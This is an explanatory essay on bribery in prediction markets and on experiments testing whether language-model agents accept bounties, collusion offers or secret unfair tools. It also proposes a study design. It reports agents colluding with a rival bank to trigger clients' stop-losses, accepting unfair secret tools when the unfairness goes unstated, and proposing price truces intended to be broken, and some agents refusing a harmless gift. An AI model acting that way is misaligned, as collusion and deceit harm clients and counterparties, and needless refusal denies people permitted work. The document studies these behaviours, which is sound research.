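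In *An Experimental Bribery Game* (2002), Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner made returning a favour costly for the person bribed. A participant playing a firm could send money to another playing an official, who then chose between two options. The firm's preferred option paid the official slightly less than the other. The official could keep the firm's money whichever option they chose, so in a single round a purely self-interested official would never choose the one the firm preferred.

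Many officials returned the favour when bribed, and harm to other participants made no apparent difference. But the same two people played together for many rounds, so an official who gave up a little in one round could hope for another bribe in the next. This makes it hard to tell whether officials acted out of gratitude or to get more bribes. When participants faced a small risk of being caught and losing all their earnings, it made bribery significantly less common, even though they tended to underestimate that risk.

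## What language-model agents do when offered a bounty or a corrupt deal

An experimenter can put the same offer to a language-model agent hundreds of times and change only the size of the bounty. None of the human market experiments did this. Galanis's LMSR markets would suit such a test. In the easiest design, a first trader who sees "yes" should raise the price from 0.50 to 0.75. If the market lasts three rounds, each agent trades only once and has no later profit to protect. Trading honestly then earns b·D(0.75‖0.50), or £13.08.

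Dividing each bounty by its acceptance threshold would make offers for different requests comparable. A profit-maximising agent should refuse when the ratio is below 1 and accept when it is above 1. The ratios below are for an agent with a belief of 0.75.

| What the payer wants | Acceptance threshold | Ratio for a £5 bounty | Ratio for a £50 bounty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay out, leaving the price at 0.50 | £13.08 | 0.38 | 3.8 |
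| Leave the price at 0.40 | £25.26 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| Leave the price at 0.30 | £42.98 | 0.12 | 1.2 |

The nearest experiments with language models test only parts of a bounty offer, such as an unpaid request to push a price, or a gift of money with no request attached. None of them pays a trader to move a price away from the trader's own estimate, so they don't measure this ratio or give an acceptance rate for bounties of any size.

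### What a language-model trader earns by trading honestly

A capable trader should expect to make £13.08, but most of Galanis's agents did much worse. Three traders who move the price from 0.50 to the correct extreme make £69.31 between them. Galanis's agents lost an average of £46 each. The first trader in a market lost about £58 on average and the second about £100, while the third made about £20. Of the eight models in the main experiment, only Gemini 3 Flash made a profit.

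A minority of markets that went badly wrong caused much of the loss. Traders in an LMSR collectively lose a lot if they drive a worthless contract close to $1. In the hardest design, 30% of markets closed within 10 cents of the wrong answer, compared with 10% for the more capable models that Galanis tested in April 2026. In the second-easiest design, all 144 markets with the more capable models closed within 10 cents of the right answer, so that design would be a better place to test bounties.

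The threshold depends on what a trader expects to make, so an agent that expects to make £13.08 by trading first should refuse £5 to stay out, even if it usually loses money that way. An experimenter would therefore need to record the agent's own estimate of the probability before making the offer.

In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) had two Claude models read news items about whether datasets would be released by a deadline. The models gave a probability for each of 12 days, and their final forecasts were roughly calibrated, meaning that events they gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. A program then used the forecasts to simulate trading under different market rules. The models did not choose any trades, and nobody offered them a bounty.

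The experimenter would have to ask for the estimate in private. In some of Galanis's markets, agents could write private notes and post public comments. The notes averaged 84 words and the comments 40, and agents sometimes withheld or misstated their signals.

The agents were more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even in nine-round markets where whoever traded in rounds 3 and 6 would trade again. Yet the first two traders were hardly more open on their last turns, when honesty could no longer cost them anything. Galanis concludes that the agents were reacting to the number of the round instead of reasoning backward from their last trade. Such an agent might also misjudge a bounty in a longer market, for example by failing to see that it could push the price, collect the money and then put the price back.

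### Agents that push a price because someone asks

An agent that distorts a price for £5 might have done it unpaid. To find out, an experimenter would need to make the same request without offering money.

Some market experiments order an agent to trade dishonestly. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) prompts Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, to identify the true answer in an LMSR market and then bet against it. In one version, the software cancels the bet if the true answer's price is already above a set threshold, and a threshold of 0.65 worked best. This design can measure how much damage dishonest trades do, but not whether a model would accept an offer to trade dishonestly, because the model never receives one.

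*A Push Down the Mountain* (Margolin, 2026) leaves the decision to the agent. Its simulation draws on the London silver-fixing lawsuit, whose complaint quotes chats in which bank traders coordinated their trades to move the price of silver. Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, plays Deutsche Bank's silver trader, with instructions to serve clients, manage risk and maximise profit. Every 15 minutes of simulated trading, it receives a market update and decides whether to trade, and its trades move the price.

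Six times in each run, another bank, UBS, asks the agent to trade in a particular direction. The first request is to help push silver down. At that point, two of the agent's clients have stop-loss orders, which sell automatically if the price falls to a set level, here 20 and 25 cents below the market. Triggering these orders costs the clients money.

Margolin ran the simulation ten times with each of five wordings. The market and the agent's instructions stayed the same.

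| Framing | What UBS added to the first request | Requests the agent went along with | Clients' losses over ten runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | Nothing | 3 of 60 (5%) | $0.76 million |
| Gain | Both banks come out ahead if the price drops | 6 of 60 (10%) | $1.21 million |
| Credit | As for gain, and the agent's weight makes it happen | 11 of 60 (18%) | $1.27 million |
| Loss | Both banks are losing money if the price stays up | 15 of 60 (25%) | $1.77 million |
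| Blame | As for loss, and UBS needs the agent to change that | 20 of 60 (33%) | $2.81 million |

The increases for credit, loss and blame are statistically significant, but the increase for gain is not. Gain framing could still have a modest effect, because with ten runs per wording the experiment could not reliably detect differences between two conditions smaller than about 25 percentage points.

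Nearly all the cooperation came early. With the four framed wordings, the agent went along with 48 of the 80 requests that came first or second in a run, but only 4 of the 160 that came later. With neutral wording, it went along with at most 3 of the 20 early requests. UBS always made the requests in the same order, so the drop may have occurred because the framing wore off or because the later requests were harder to accept.

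UBS offered no money, and its wording did not change what any trade would earn, so a trader who compared only profits would have had no reason to respond differently to the five wordings. In one update that Margolin reproduces from a run with blame framing, the agent holds no silver and has made neither a profit nor a loss that day, so UBS's claim that both banks are losing money is false for the agent.

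Gain framing is the closest to a bounty because it promises a benefit for cooperating, and it had the smallest effect. But UBS names no sum, and the benefit would come from the market.

Margolin also varied the stakes for the agent's own bank. In some runs, management reported a $4 million loss and warned that the desk would close after another loss. In others, it reported a $4 million profit and promised expansion after another gain. Pressure from management raised trading volume 10 to 19 times but did not make the agent more likely to collude. Support for UBS from a second bank had more effect under one wording, "credit", raising cooperation from 18% to 40%.

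These percentages do not measure intent, because Margolin counted any trade in the direction UBS wanted, even if the agent would have sold anyway. The client losses in the table also leave out what the agent's own bank gained or lost by cooperating, which is needed to work out an acceptance threshold. The agent was a small model run in compressed form, with replies limited to 300 tokens, or about 200 words. A more capable model might notice that it had no losing position to protect.

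### Accepting an unfair advantage

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents something of value other than money for acting against other players' interests. Four agents played a game, and one could accept or refuse a secret tool to share with a partner of its choice. The tool was either a private message channel or a stream of strategic hints that the other two players would not see. The offer stated that the tool was secret and unfair to those players.

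In one game, Liar's Bar, players put cards face down, claim that they match a target card and risk elimination if caught bluffing. Partners with a secret channel can tell each other their cards and agree not to challenge each other's bluffs. In the other game, Cleanup, players compete for apples but must also keep a shared river clean or the apples stop growing.

Zeng and Rudzicz made each offer 500 times to the smallest models and 100 times to the rest. The table gives the percentage of offers each model accepted. The middle columns are for prompts without the instruction to maximise points and survival. The last column is for two other tools available to every player on equal terms.

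| Model | Secret channel | Secret hints | Channel, no instruction to maximise | Hints, no instruction to maximise | Fair tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven open-weight models | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 14 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 100 | 68 | 24 | 95–96 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
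| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent loses nothing by accepting, and accepting may help it win, so the acceptance threshold is zero. An agent that wants only points should always accept, and ten of the twelve models nearly always did. Their acceptance doesn't show whether any of them would have given up points to get the tool, as a bribed trader gives up profit to get a bounty.

The results for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 show how much an agent's stated goal can matter. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14% when the prompt no longer told it to maximise. In a bounty experiment, an agent told to maximise its account and one with no stated goal could respond quite differently to the same £5, so the experimenter would need to choose the instruction before calling either response a mistake.

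The two models that refused every unfair offer seem to have done so for different reasons. Qwen2.5-72B refused the secret tools but accepted the fair ones, so it distinguished between them, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused both.

Both models changed their answers when Zeng and Rudzicz described the same secret tools neutrally, without mentioning unfairness. Qwen2.5-72B then accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel 100% of the time and the hints 49% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the openly unfair offer and accepted the neutral one.

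A payer could use the same trick with a bounty by calling it a rebate or a performance fee. The name would not change how much profit the trader gives up, so a trader who looked only at profit would give the same answer. The results for the secret tools suggest that a language model's answer might depend on the name, so a bounty experiment with only one wording could easily overstate or understate how corruptible a model is.

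Accepting a tool did not guarantee an alliance, because the chosen partner also had to agree. GPT-4.1 accepted every hint offer and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner in 97% of them, but Claude refused every invitation, so only 3% of the offers led to a working alliance. DeepSeek-R1 did much the same, and its rate was 5%. When tools did become active in games between smaller models, partners coordinated against the other players and created lasting score gaps.

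### Deals that agents make and then break

Agents also make corrupt deals with one another when their only instruction is to make money. The Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes research by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in simulated businesses. Twenty models each ran a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500 and a small stock of snacks and drinks. The instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct.

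In some runs, four agents competed and could email one another. Three formed a cartel to fix prices. The cartel broke down when one member discovered that another was charging less than agreed. Cartel members can profit directly from higher prices, so unlike a bribed trader, they don't need an outsider to pay them.

A later Andon Labs test included an offer much closer to a bounty. According to Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine*, Claude Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and offered them large discounts on stock if they followed its retail prices. A rival that aims only to maximize profit should refuse if charging Claude's higher prices would cost it more than the discount saved.

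The agents often broke their agreements. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 for a drink, then charged $2.14 itself. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 price agreements, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Claude Opus 5's reasoning logs show that it proposed some truces intending to break them immediately.

Bribing an agent like this in advance would be risky. The trader in the running example believes 0.90 and can expect to make $36.81 from honest trading. If a payer hands over $5 first and has no way to get it back, the agent can promise to push the price to 0.30, trade honestly anyway and expect to end up with $41.81. The bribe would then have no effect on the price. An experiment on bounties should therefore pay only after the trade and measure agents' actions rather than their promises. Margolin scored what the silver trader told UBS separately from what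 it traded.

### Turning money down

Some agents refuse money even when they don't have to do anything for it. In *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues gave eleven agents the details of a $5 prepaid card and told them it was a thank-you gift to spend on whatever they liked. Seven refused, one stalled without making a purchase, and three gave the money to charity.

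Keeping the gift would cost the agent nothing, so the acceptance threshold is again zero. An agent that wanted money for any purpose, including charity, should have accepted. Refusing $5 here is different from refusing $5 to give up an honest profit of $36.81, although a results table would list both as a refusal of $5.

The agents' explanations had little to do with the amount offered. Several objected to handling card details. One told the researchers to freeze the card because they had exposed its number, and another decided the card was stolen and the offer was a scam. Claude Code, a programming agent, replied that it had no use for purchases. It had also found a draft of the paper in its working folder and realised it was in a study.

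Agents running the same company's models sometimes behaved differently. An agent running GPT 5.1 refused, while one running GPT 5.3 picked a charity and asked the researchers to complete the payment. ChatGPT's browser agent donated to a digital-rights group when it had access to a stored profile of its user, a security researcher. Without that access, it donated to a medical charity.

Eleven trials are too few to compare models, and three of the seven refusals came from versions of Claude. Cesarano and colleagues wrote the paper for SIGBOVIK, a humorous computer-science conference, but the card and the donations were real. The results suggest that anyone testing bounties could avoid refusals that are really about credit-card security by crediting the money to the agent's trading account.

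An inducement can also make an agent less cooperative. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) had agents act as auditors and sent them messages pushing them to change an estimate. Some messages also included a hint about the agent's career or future employment. The hint did not make agents yield more in any of the twelve settings.

The fairest comparison is with messages that had extra text of the same length but no inducement. Compared with these, the hint reduced movement in the requested direction and made agents 41 percentage points more likely to escalate the matter. Agents were also 59 points more likely to call the message a threat, so they had evidently noticed the hint.

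The hints were not offers of cash, and they praised the agent, which alone may have made it suspicious. One version of the extra text, stating that a partner had already reviewed the file and found it in order, made agents yield less even without a hint. Still, an auditor has a professional duty to report this kind of pressure, and a language model may treat a bribe as a reason to report the payer before it considers the amount.

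That possibility affects how an experimenter should measure acceptance. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked six language models whether to accept an inconvenience on a user's behalf, such as a long walk or an hour's wait, for payments of €0.10 to €1,000. From the answers, it estimated the payment at which each model would accept half the time. Some models were very cautious. Mixtral, for example, turned down €1,000 for a 10-kilometre walk.

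An experimenter could use the same method to find the bounty that an agent accepts half the time, then divide that bounty by the threshold. A ratio near 1 would fit a profit-maximiser, provided the agent nearly always refused smaller bounties and accepted larger ones.

However, the method assumes that acceptance rises with the payment. A model might accept £5 but report an offer of £500 as an attempted bribe. Acceptance would then fall as the bounty grew, even though only the larger offer was worth taking.

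## Whether language models compare an offer with what they would otherwise earn

An agent that accepts £5 to stay out of a market where it could expect to make £13.08 has accepted too little. It may have overlooked the £13.08, or known about it and taken the £5 anyway. An experimenter can learn more by varying what the agent would earn by refusing and seeing whether its answers change.

### Offers that are worth refusing

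*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tests whether twelve small open-weight models compare an offer with what they would get by rejecting it. The models play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. A rejection normally leaves both with nothing, so a player who only wants points should accept any offer, although people tend to reject offers below about a third of the total. In one variant, the player who rejects gets 40 points. A player who only wants points should then reject offers below 40 and accept offers above it, just as a trader should reject a bounty below the acceptance threshold.

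Each model received the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, under both rules. A model's cut-off is the level below which it mostly rejected offers. The table shows how the cut-offs changed when rejecting an offer earned 40 points.

| Change in the cut-off | Number of models |
| --- | --- |
| Moved to the right place | 1 |
| Moved part of the way | 2 |
| Appeared for the first time, but too low | 1 |
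| Did not move | 3 |
| Moved the wrong way | 2 |
| No clear cut-off when rejection paid 40 | 3 |

Only R1-Distill got this right. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 points in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. It was also the only model trained to reason before answering, which may be why it did better, but one model is too few to be sure.

Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in all 540 games, including offers of 10 points when it could have had 40 by refusing. Accepting all nine offers earns 32 points per game on average, while choosing correctly earns almost 42.

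An average acceptance rate would hide most of these differences. A player who chooses correctly rejects six of the nine offers, but a player who rejects two-thirds of offers at random also rejects six on average. Counting correct choices doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model that rejects everything is right about six of the eight offers where the choice matters. Gemma-2 and Qwen1.5 rejected nearly everything even when rejection earned nothing, but their high rejection rates could look like a sensible response to the guaranteed 40 points.

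The result also depends on which offers the models receive. Bin Tareaf first had each model bargain with a copy of itself, so it saw only the offers its copy made. Seven of nine models never received an offer between 30 and 40 points, the only range where a model following the usual human cut-off would answer differently from one following the payoffs.

A bounty experiment could go wrong in the same way. Suppose half the bounties are below the threshold and half are above it. A profit-maximising agent accepts 50% of them. So does an agent that chooses at random, or one that takes every small bounty and reports every large one as an attempted bribe. To tell these agents apart, the experimenter has to look at acceptance separately for each size of bounty.

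### Agents that never work out the honest profit

The simplest explanation for accepting £5 is that the agent never works out what it would earn by trading. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, found that many models ignore market depth, one of the main things that determines this profit. Their agents traded in a version of Kyle's market, described earlier, and learned an asset's value before choosing how much to buy or sell. More random trading by uninformed traders makes the market deeper, so each order moves the price less. If depth quadruples, an informed trader with no informed rivals should trade four times as much.

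The table gives the average order for each unit of the asset's value, when the agent was the only informed trader.

| Agent | Shallow market | Market four times as deep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4-nano without reasoning | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4-nano with reasoning | 0.48 | 1.88 |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Most profitable order | 0.50 | 2.00 |

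Across the seven models tested without reasoning, orders rose by 6% to 52%, when they should have risen by 300%. GPT-5.4-nano barely adjusted without reasoning but adjusted almost perfectly with it, so the choice of model cannot explain this difference.

GPT-5.5 also traded at the equilibrium level when it had informed rivals. In the deep market it ordered 1.41 per unit of value with one rival and 1.14 with two, compared with equilibrium orders of 1.41 and 1.15. No other model matched the equilibrium in all these cases. GPT-5.4-nano with reasoning roughly halved its order whether it had one rival or two.

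In an LMSR, the trade that earns £13.08 on average when the depth parameter b is 100 earns £1.31 when b is 10 and £130.80 when b is 1,000. An agent that ignores depth might give the same answer to a £5 offer in all three markets, although it should accept only when b is 10.

Telling an agent how prices work may not be enough for it to choose a better order. When Tran and Yu stated the pricing rule in the prompt, Qwen3-8B raised its orders by 33% in the deeper market, compared with 24% without the rule. The prompt contained the information needed to work out a better order, but the model did not use it.

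Galanis reproduces a similar mistake from one of the LMSR markets. The first trader correctly put the probability at 0.75. Its best trade was to buy about 110 contracts, which would have moved the price from 0.50 to 0.75. Instead, it bought 534 and moved the price to about 0.995. In its private note, it described this price as "still below my true belief". At the trader's estimate of 0.75, that purchase loses about £65 on average. The contract happened to pay out, so the trader made about £69. The prompt listed how far trades of various sizes would move the price, but not what they would earn on average.

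This makes it harder to say what such an agent gives up by taking a bounty. It could earn the £13.08 by trading well, but if it would actually buy 534 contracts, accepting £5 to stay out leaves it about £70 better off on average. An experimenter therefore needs to record what the agent does without an offer, and use its stated probability to work out what that trade is worth. Otherwise an agent that trades badly could look the same as one that accepts too little.

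If an agent accepts £5 only because it hasn't worked out what honest trading would earn, it should refuse once the offer includes that figure, which is £13.08 on average. If it accepts just as often, there must be another reason.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that showing an agent both the offer and what it would otherwise earn may work better than telling it to think harder. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested four older models in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, because your bid affects whether you win but not what you pay. A prompt that laid out the possible outcomes roughly halved the models' bidding errors. Prompts that told models to plan ahead or think about their opponents made play worse overall across the auction and a school-choice task.

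### What the agent believes it would earn

Whether an agent should accept an offer also depends on its estimate of the probability. In the easiest of Galanis's designs, a first trader who sees "yes" should put the probability at 0.75. If its estimate is 0.60 instead, its expected profit is only £2.01, so it is right to accept £5. The agent has then compared the two amounts correctly but started from a wrong estimate.

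Wrong estimates are more likely when an agent has to infer other traders' signals. Galanis formed twelve teams of three agents from eight models, and the agents in each team traded in turn for three, six or nine rounds. Markets opened at 0.30, 0.50 or 0.70. Some markets allowed public comments, which made no detectable difference to accuracy. In the two middle designs, the contract paid out only if all three signals were "yes". In one, the third trader saw "no" and so knew the contract was worthless. In the other, all three saw "yes", and the third trader had to infer the other two signals from the prices.

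The table gives the median final price of the winning contract for all twelve teams. It also gives the share of markets that ended within 10 cents of the right answer for the four most capable teams in the main experiment and the newer models that Galanis tested in April 2026.

| Design | Median, all teams | Near the right answer, top four teams | Near the right answer, newer models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
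| Pays if at least two signals are "yes" | almost 1 | 66% | 81% |
| Pays if all three are "yes", third trader sees "no" | almost 1 | 87% | 100% |
| Pays if all three are "yes", everyone sees "yes" | 0.73 | 44% | 51% |
| Pays if exactly two are "yes", each agent sees the others' signals | 0.50 | 22% | 17% |

In the hardest design, two-thirds of the newer models' markets ended within 10 cents of 0.50. An agent that put the probability at 0.50 when the price was also 0.50 would expect no profit from trading, so it would think it was giving up nothing by accepting £5, even though someone who knew the answer might see it giving up a large profit.

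Longer markets make the comparison harder, because honest profit includes whatever the agent could earn in later rounds. Galanis told some agents to maximise their profit over all rounds and others to consider only the current round. The instruction had no detectable effect on accuracy, although the experiment could have missed a small one. The agents' comments, described earlier, also suggest that they weren't planning backward from their last trade, so a three-round market in which each agent trades once is a safer place to test bounties.

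### Taking a certain sum over an uncertain gain

An agent might calculate correctly and still prefer a certain £5 to the trade worth £13.08 on average, because the trade makes £40.55 if the event happens but loses £69.31 if it doesn't. Under the exponential utility used earlier, any trader cautious enough to turn down a coin flip that wins £100 or loses £34 would prefer the £5. This caution isn't a mistake unless the agent's instructions are to maximise its average profit.

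Caution doesn't explain Qwen3-8B's choices in the ultimatum game, since both the 10 points and the 40 points were certain. It also can't explain accepting £5 to push a price to 0.30. A trader who thinks the probability is 0.75 expects to lose £29.90 on that trade and could lose more, so a cautious trader has even more reason to refuse.

An experimenter could test the explanation in two ways. One is to replace the honest trade with a guaranteed £13.08, in which case a cautious agent should turn down £5. The other is to compare offers to stay out with offers to push the price, since an agent that accepts £5 for either request is not just avoiding risk.

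### Reading the offer as an instruction

Language models learn to do what messages ask of them, so an agent may respond to the request "sell until the price reaches 0.30" and give little weight to the money offered. In the silver-market simulation described earlier, an agent sometimes complied with a rival bank that offered no payment.

A number in a prompt can affect what a model does even without a request. Tran and Yu trained very small models to set prices, then added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to their prompts. Twelve of nineteen trained models kept to that price instead of the one they had learned to set. Larger models may be less affected, but an offer that mentions 0.30 could move an agent's price toward 0.30 regardless of how much the offer pays.

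Qwen3-8B may generally tend to go along with others unless told to act in its own interest. Besides accepting every offer, it cooperated in every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better in any single round by defecting. It also put all its points into a shared fund that returned only 0.4 points to each player per point contributed. When Bin Tareaf gave it a self-interested character to play, it stopped cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma entirely.

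The form of a question can strongly affect a model's answer. Swapping the order in which the two actions were listed lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. In the auctions, Zhu and colleagues compared sealed bids with a rising price at which each bidder chose whether to stay or leave. Both formats used the same rules to decide the winner and the payment. The four models' average sealed bids were $0.50 to $5.30 below what the item was worth to them, while the gap with the rising price was $0.10 to $1.20. An agent asked to choose between "accept" and "refuse" might also behave differently from one that sees the bounty listed beside the expected result of each trade.

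An unpaid request is the clearest test of whether the money affects an agent's decision. An agent that treats the offer as an instruction should comply about as often without payment as for £5. If it ignores the unpaid request but accepts the £5, the money must have had some influence.

### Not caring about simulated money

Simulated rewards can be enough to guide a model's choices, so an agent might prefer £13.08 to £5 in a simulated market even though nobody can spend the pounds. GPT-5.5 placed the most profitable orders in Tran and Yu's simulated market when its prompt simply told it to maximise its total profit. R1-Distill gave up small offers for larger payments in a game played for points.

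Models may still respond to the size of the numbers instead of the value they represent. In a separate pricing game, Tran and Yu multiplied every amount of money by ten, which should leave prices unchanged relative to costs. Relative prices changed in six of the seven open-weight set-ups they tested. Qwen3-8B's relative prices, for example, fell from well above the level a monopolist would choose to about that level. An agent might therefore respond differently to the same offer stated as £5, 500 pence or 5,000 tokens worth a tenth of a penny each.

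If an agent is indifferent to simulated money, the size of the bounty should not affect its answer, and it should not trade for profit even when nobody offers it a bounty. An agent that reliably refuses £5 and accepts £50 values the money. If an agent doesn't show this pattern, the experimenter could promise to donate its final balance to charity and see whether its answers change.

### Repeating a pattern from familiar games

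Models are trained on reports of many economic experiments and may repeat what people did in them. Qwen3-32B had no cut-off in the ordinary ultimatum game. Once rejection paid 40 points, it rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, although rejecting them would have earned it 7 and 3 points more. Its new cut-off, between 30 and 33, is close to the usual human cut-off of a third, and Bin Tareaf concludes that the model had memorised the human one.

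People often defect in the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma because nobody can retaliate. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always better, including in the last round. The same model, Qwen3-32B, cooperated throughout the first nine rounds but still defected in 32% of final rounds.

However, a model may know about a game without using that knowledge. Galanis's hardest design is based on a well-known puzzle in which each of three girls sees the others' hats and must work out the colour of her own. The models described the puzzle fairly accurately when asked about it separately, but none seems to have recognised it in the market. In Bin Tareaf's experiments, whether a model could name a game did not predict how it played.

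A memorised cut-off should stay the same when honest profit changes. An experimenter could raise b from 100 to 1,000, which raises the honest profit from £13.08 to £130.80, and state the new figure in the offer. An agent that still starts accepting at the same bounty is probably relying on a fixed rule. If the cut-off rises about tenfold, the agent is using the stated profit. Stating the figure is important because an agent that had to calculate it, and couldn't, might also keep the same cut-off.

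### An experiment to separate the explanations

A good first test would use Galanis's easiest design, which has three rounds, b = 100, an opening price of 0.50 and no public comments. The experimenter gives the first trader a "yes" signal and tells it to maximise the average final balance of one account, which receives both trading profit and any bounty. Before making an offer, the experimenter privately asks the trader for its probability. In some runs the experimenter makes no offer, to see how the trader would act without one.

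In the other runs, the payer asks the agent either to stay out or to leave the price at 0.30. For an agent that believes the probability is 0.75, the threshold is £13.08 for staying out and £42.98 for leaving the price at 0.30. The bounties would be £0, £5, £10, £12, £14, £20 and £50 for the first request, and £0, £5, £20, £40, £46, £60 and £150 for the second. The experimenter pays only after the trade.

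Some offers state the expected result of accepting and of refusing, while others leave the agent to work these out. In another version, an agent that refuses gets a guaranteed £13.08 instead of making a trade. The table shows how an agent that believes the probability is 0.75 should respond under four explanations of its behaviour.

| Agent | £0 to stay out | £5 to stay out | £5 to stay out, expected profit stated | £5 or a guaranteed £13.08 | £5 to leave the price at 0.30 |
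| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximises average profit | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Ignores trading profit unless told | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| Strongly prefers certainty | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| Follows the payer's request | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

An agent that doesn't value simulated money might also accept every offer. Runs without an offer help to distinguish it from an agent that follows requests, which may trade sensibly when nobody asks it to distort the price.

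More than one explanation may apply to the same agent, and the results could show how much each contributes. Suppose an agent accepts a £3 bounty half the time. Stating the honest profit raises the bounty needed for that acceptance rate to £9, and also making the profit certain raises it to £13. Not calculating the honest profit would then account for about £6 of the shortfall, and risk aversion for about £4.

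To test the effect of wording, the experimenter describes the same payment as a bounty, a bribe, a rebate or a performance fee, and sometimes gives the amount in pence. They also swap the order of "accept" and "refuse" and rewrite the market's rules in several ways. In Tran and Yu's shallow market, where the best order was 0.50, rewording the instructions raised Qwen3-8B's average order from 0.66 to as much as 1.32. Running one wording a thousand times would therefore measure the response to that wording precisely, but might not predict the response to others.

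If an agent trades with a client's money, raising the honest profit makes accepting the bounty more costly to the agent and more harmful to the client, so a refusal could come from either concern. To separate them, the experimenter can keep the agent's own payoffs the same and add a client account that loses £0, £10 or £1,000 if the agent accepts. An agent that cares only about its own balance should give the same answer each time. If the agent accepts £20 to stay out when the client loses nothing but refuses when the client loses £1,000, it is giving weight to the client's interests.

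The experimenter should judge agents by what they do, because their explanations can be misleading. In Zhu and colleagues' auctions, prompts that improved the bids did not produce a matching improvement in the models' written plans. Tran and Yu found that several models wrote about price wars or retaliation, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. An agent could similarly mention the £13.08 in its reasoning and then take the £5.

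## How market design changes the price of a bribe

A payer who wants the price at 0.30 could sell the contracts themselves instead of bribing a trader. Suppose the price is 0.90, the payer believes the event has a 0.90 probability, and b = $100. Selling until the price reaches 0.30 loses the payer $109.86 if the event happens and makes $194.59 if it doesn't, for an average loss of $79.42. This loss is b·D(0.90‖0.30), the same as the acceptance threshold, so the payer saves no money by bribing a profit-maximising trader.

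A payer who thinks the price is too high does better by trading than by bribing someone else to trade. A payer who believes the probability is 0.50 expects to make $42.36 on the same sale, while a trader who believes it is 0.90 would want $79.42 to make the sale for them.

### When a bribe is cheaper than trading

Bribing a trader can be worthwhile if the trader can do something the payer can't. A company may let only its staff trade, or the payer may have reached a limit on how many contracts one person can hold. Other traders may take a developer's trade more seriously than a stranger's, if they can see who made it. Only someone with private information can withhold it. In the market on whether both coins show heads, Bob can't correct the price if Alice takes a bribe to stay silent. But if she trades honestly and the payer then pushes the price back, Bob can undo the push because he has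 already seen her price.

A bribe is also cheaper if the trader asks for too little. An agent that accepts $5 for the $79.42 distortion saves the payer $74.42 at the expense of the agent's account owner.

Suppose this agent moves the price from 0.50 to 0.30, and an honest trader who believes the probability is 0.90 then raises the price to 0.90. The honest trader expects to make $79.42. The agent loses $37.61 on average, after counting the $5 bribe, whereas honest trading would have earned it $36.81. The payer has spent $5 on a brief dip in the price, or nothing if the bribe depended on the closing price.

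But the payer can afford to try again, because the $79.42 that one honest-priced bribe would cost buys 15 pushes at $5 each. Each correction from 0.30 to 0.90 puts $194.59 of an honest trader's money at risk, so ten corrections tie up $1,946 in response to $50 of bribes. Correcting the price is profitable on average, but the honest traders could run out of cash before the payer runs out of willing agents.

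### Deeper markets and position limits

The table shows the least a payer must spend to keep the price at 0.30 when every trader believes it should be 0.90. Each row after the first shows the effect of one change to the market.

| Market | Traders who compare payoffs | Agents that accept $5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One trader, b = $100 | $79.42 | $5 |
| b = $1,000 | $794.16 | $5 |
| Five traders with the same information | $397.08 | $25 |
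| Price averaged over ten hours, with a correction every hour | $794.16 | $50 |
| 10% chance of losing a $500 deposit | $129.42 | $5 |

Deepening the market raises the threshold in proportion to b, but it also raises the patron's maximum loss, from $69.31 to $693.15 in this example. Each extra dollar the patron risks adds about $1.15 to the cost of this distortion.

An agent may accept a $5 bribe however deep the market is, but it needs a lot of cash to move a deep market far. With $100, it can push the price from 0.50 to about 0.18 when the depth parameter b is $100, but only to about 0.45 when b is $1,000. Honest traders also need more cash to correct the price in a deeper market, so depth helps most when they have more money than the bribed agents.

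*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated an election market with one very rich trader whose estimate was biased. The market usually corrected the price quickly. The size of the distortion depended on the rich trader's share of the market's money, and the distortion lasted longer when other traders copied the market price or were slow to learn.

The paper suggests considering limits on trade sizes or total budgets. PredictIt, an older US market, capped positions at $3,500 as of 2025, whereas the exchange Kalshi announced in 2024 that it could handle single trades of up to $100 million. A cap limits how much a bribed agent can trade, even if the agent would accept any offer. But it also gives a payer who has reached the cap a reason to bribe other people, and it can stop a well-informed trader from fully correcting a price.

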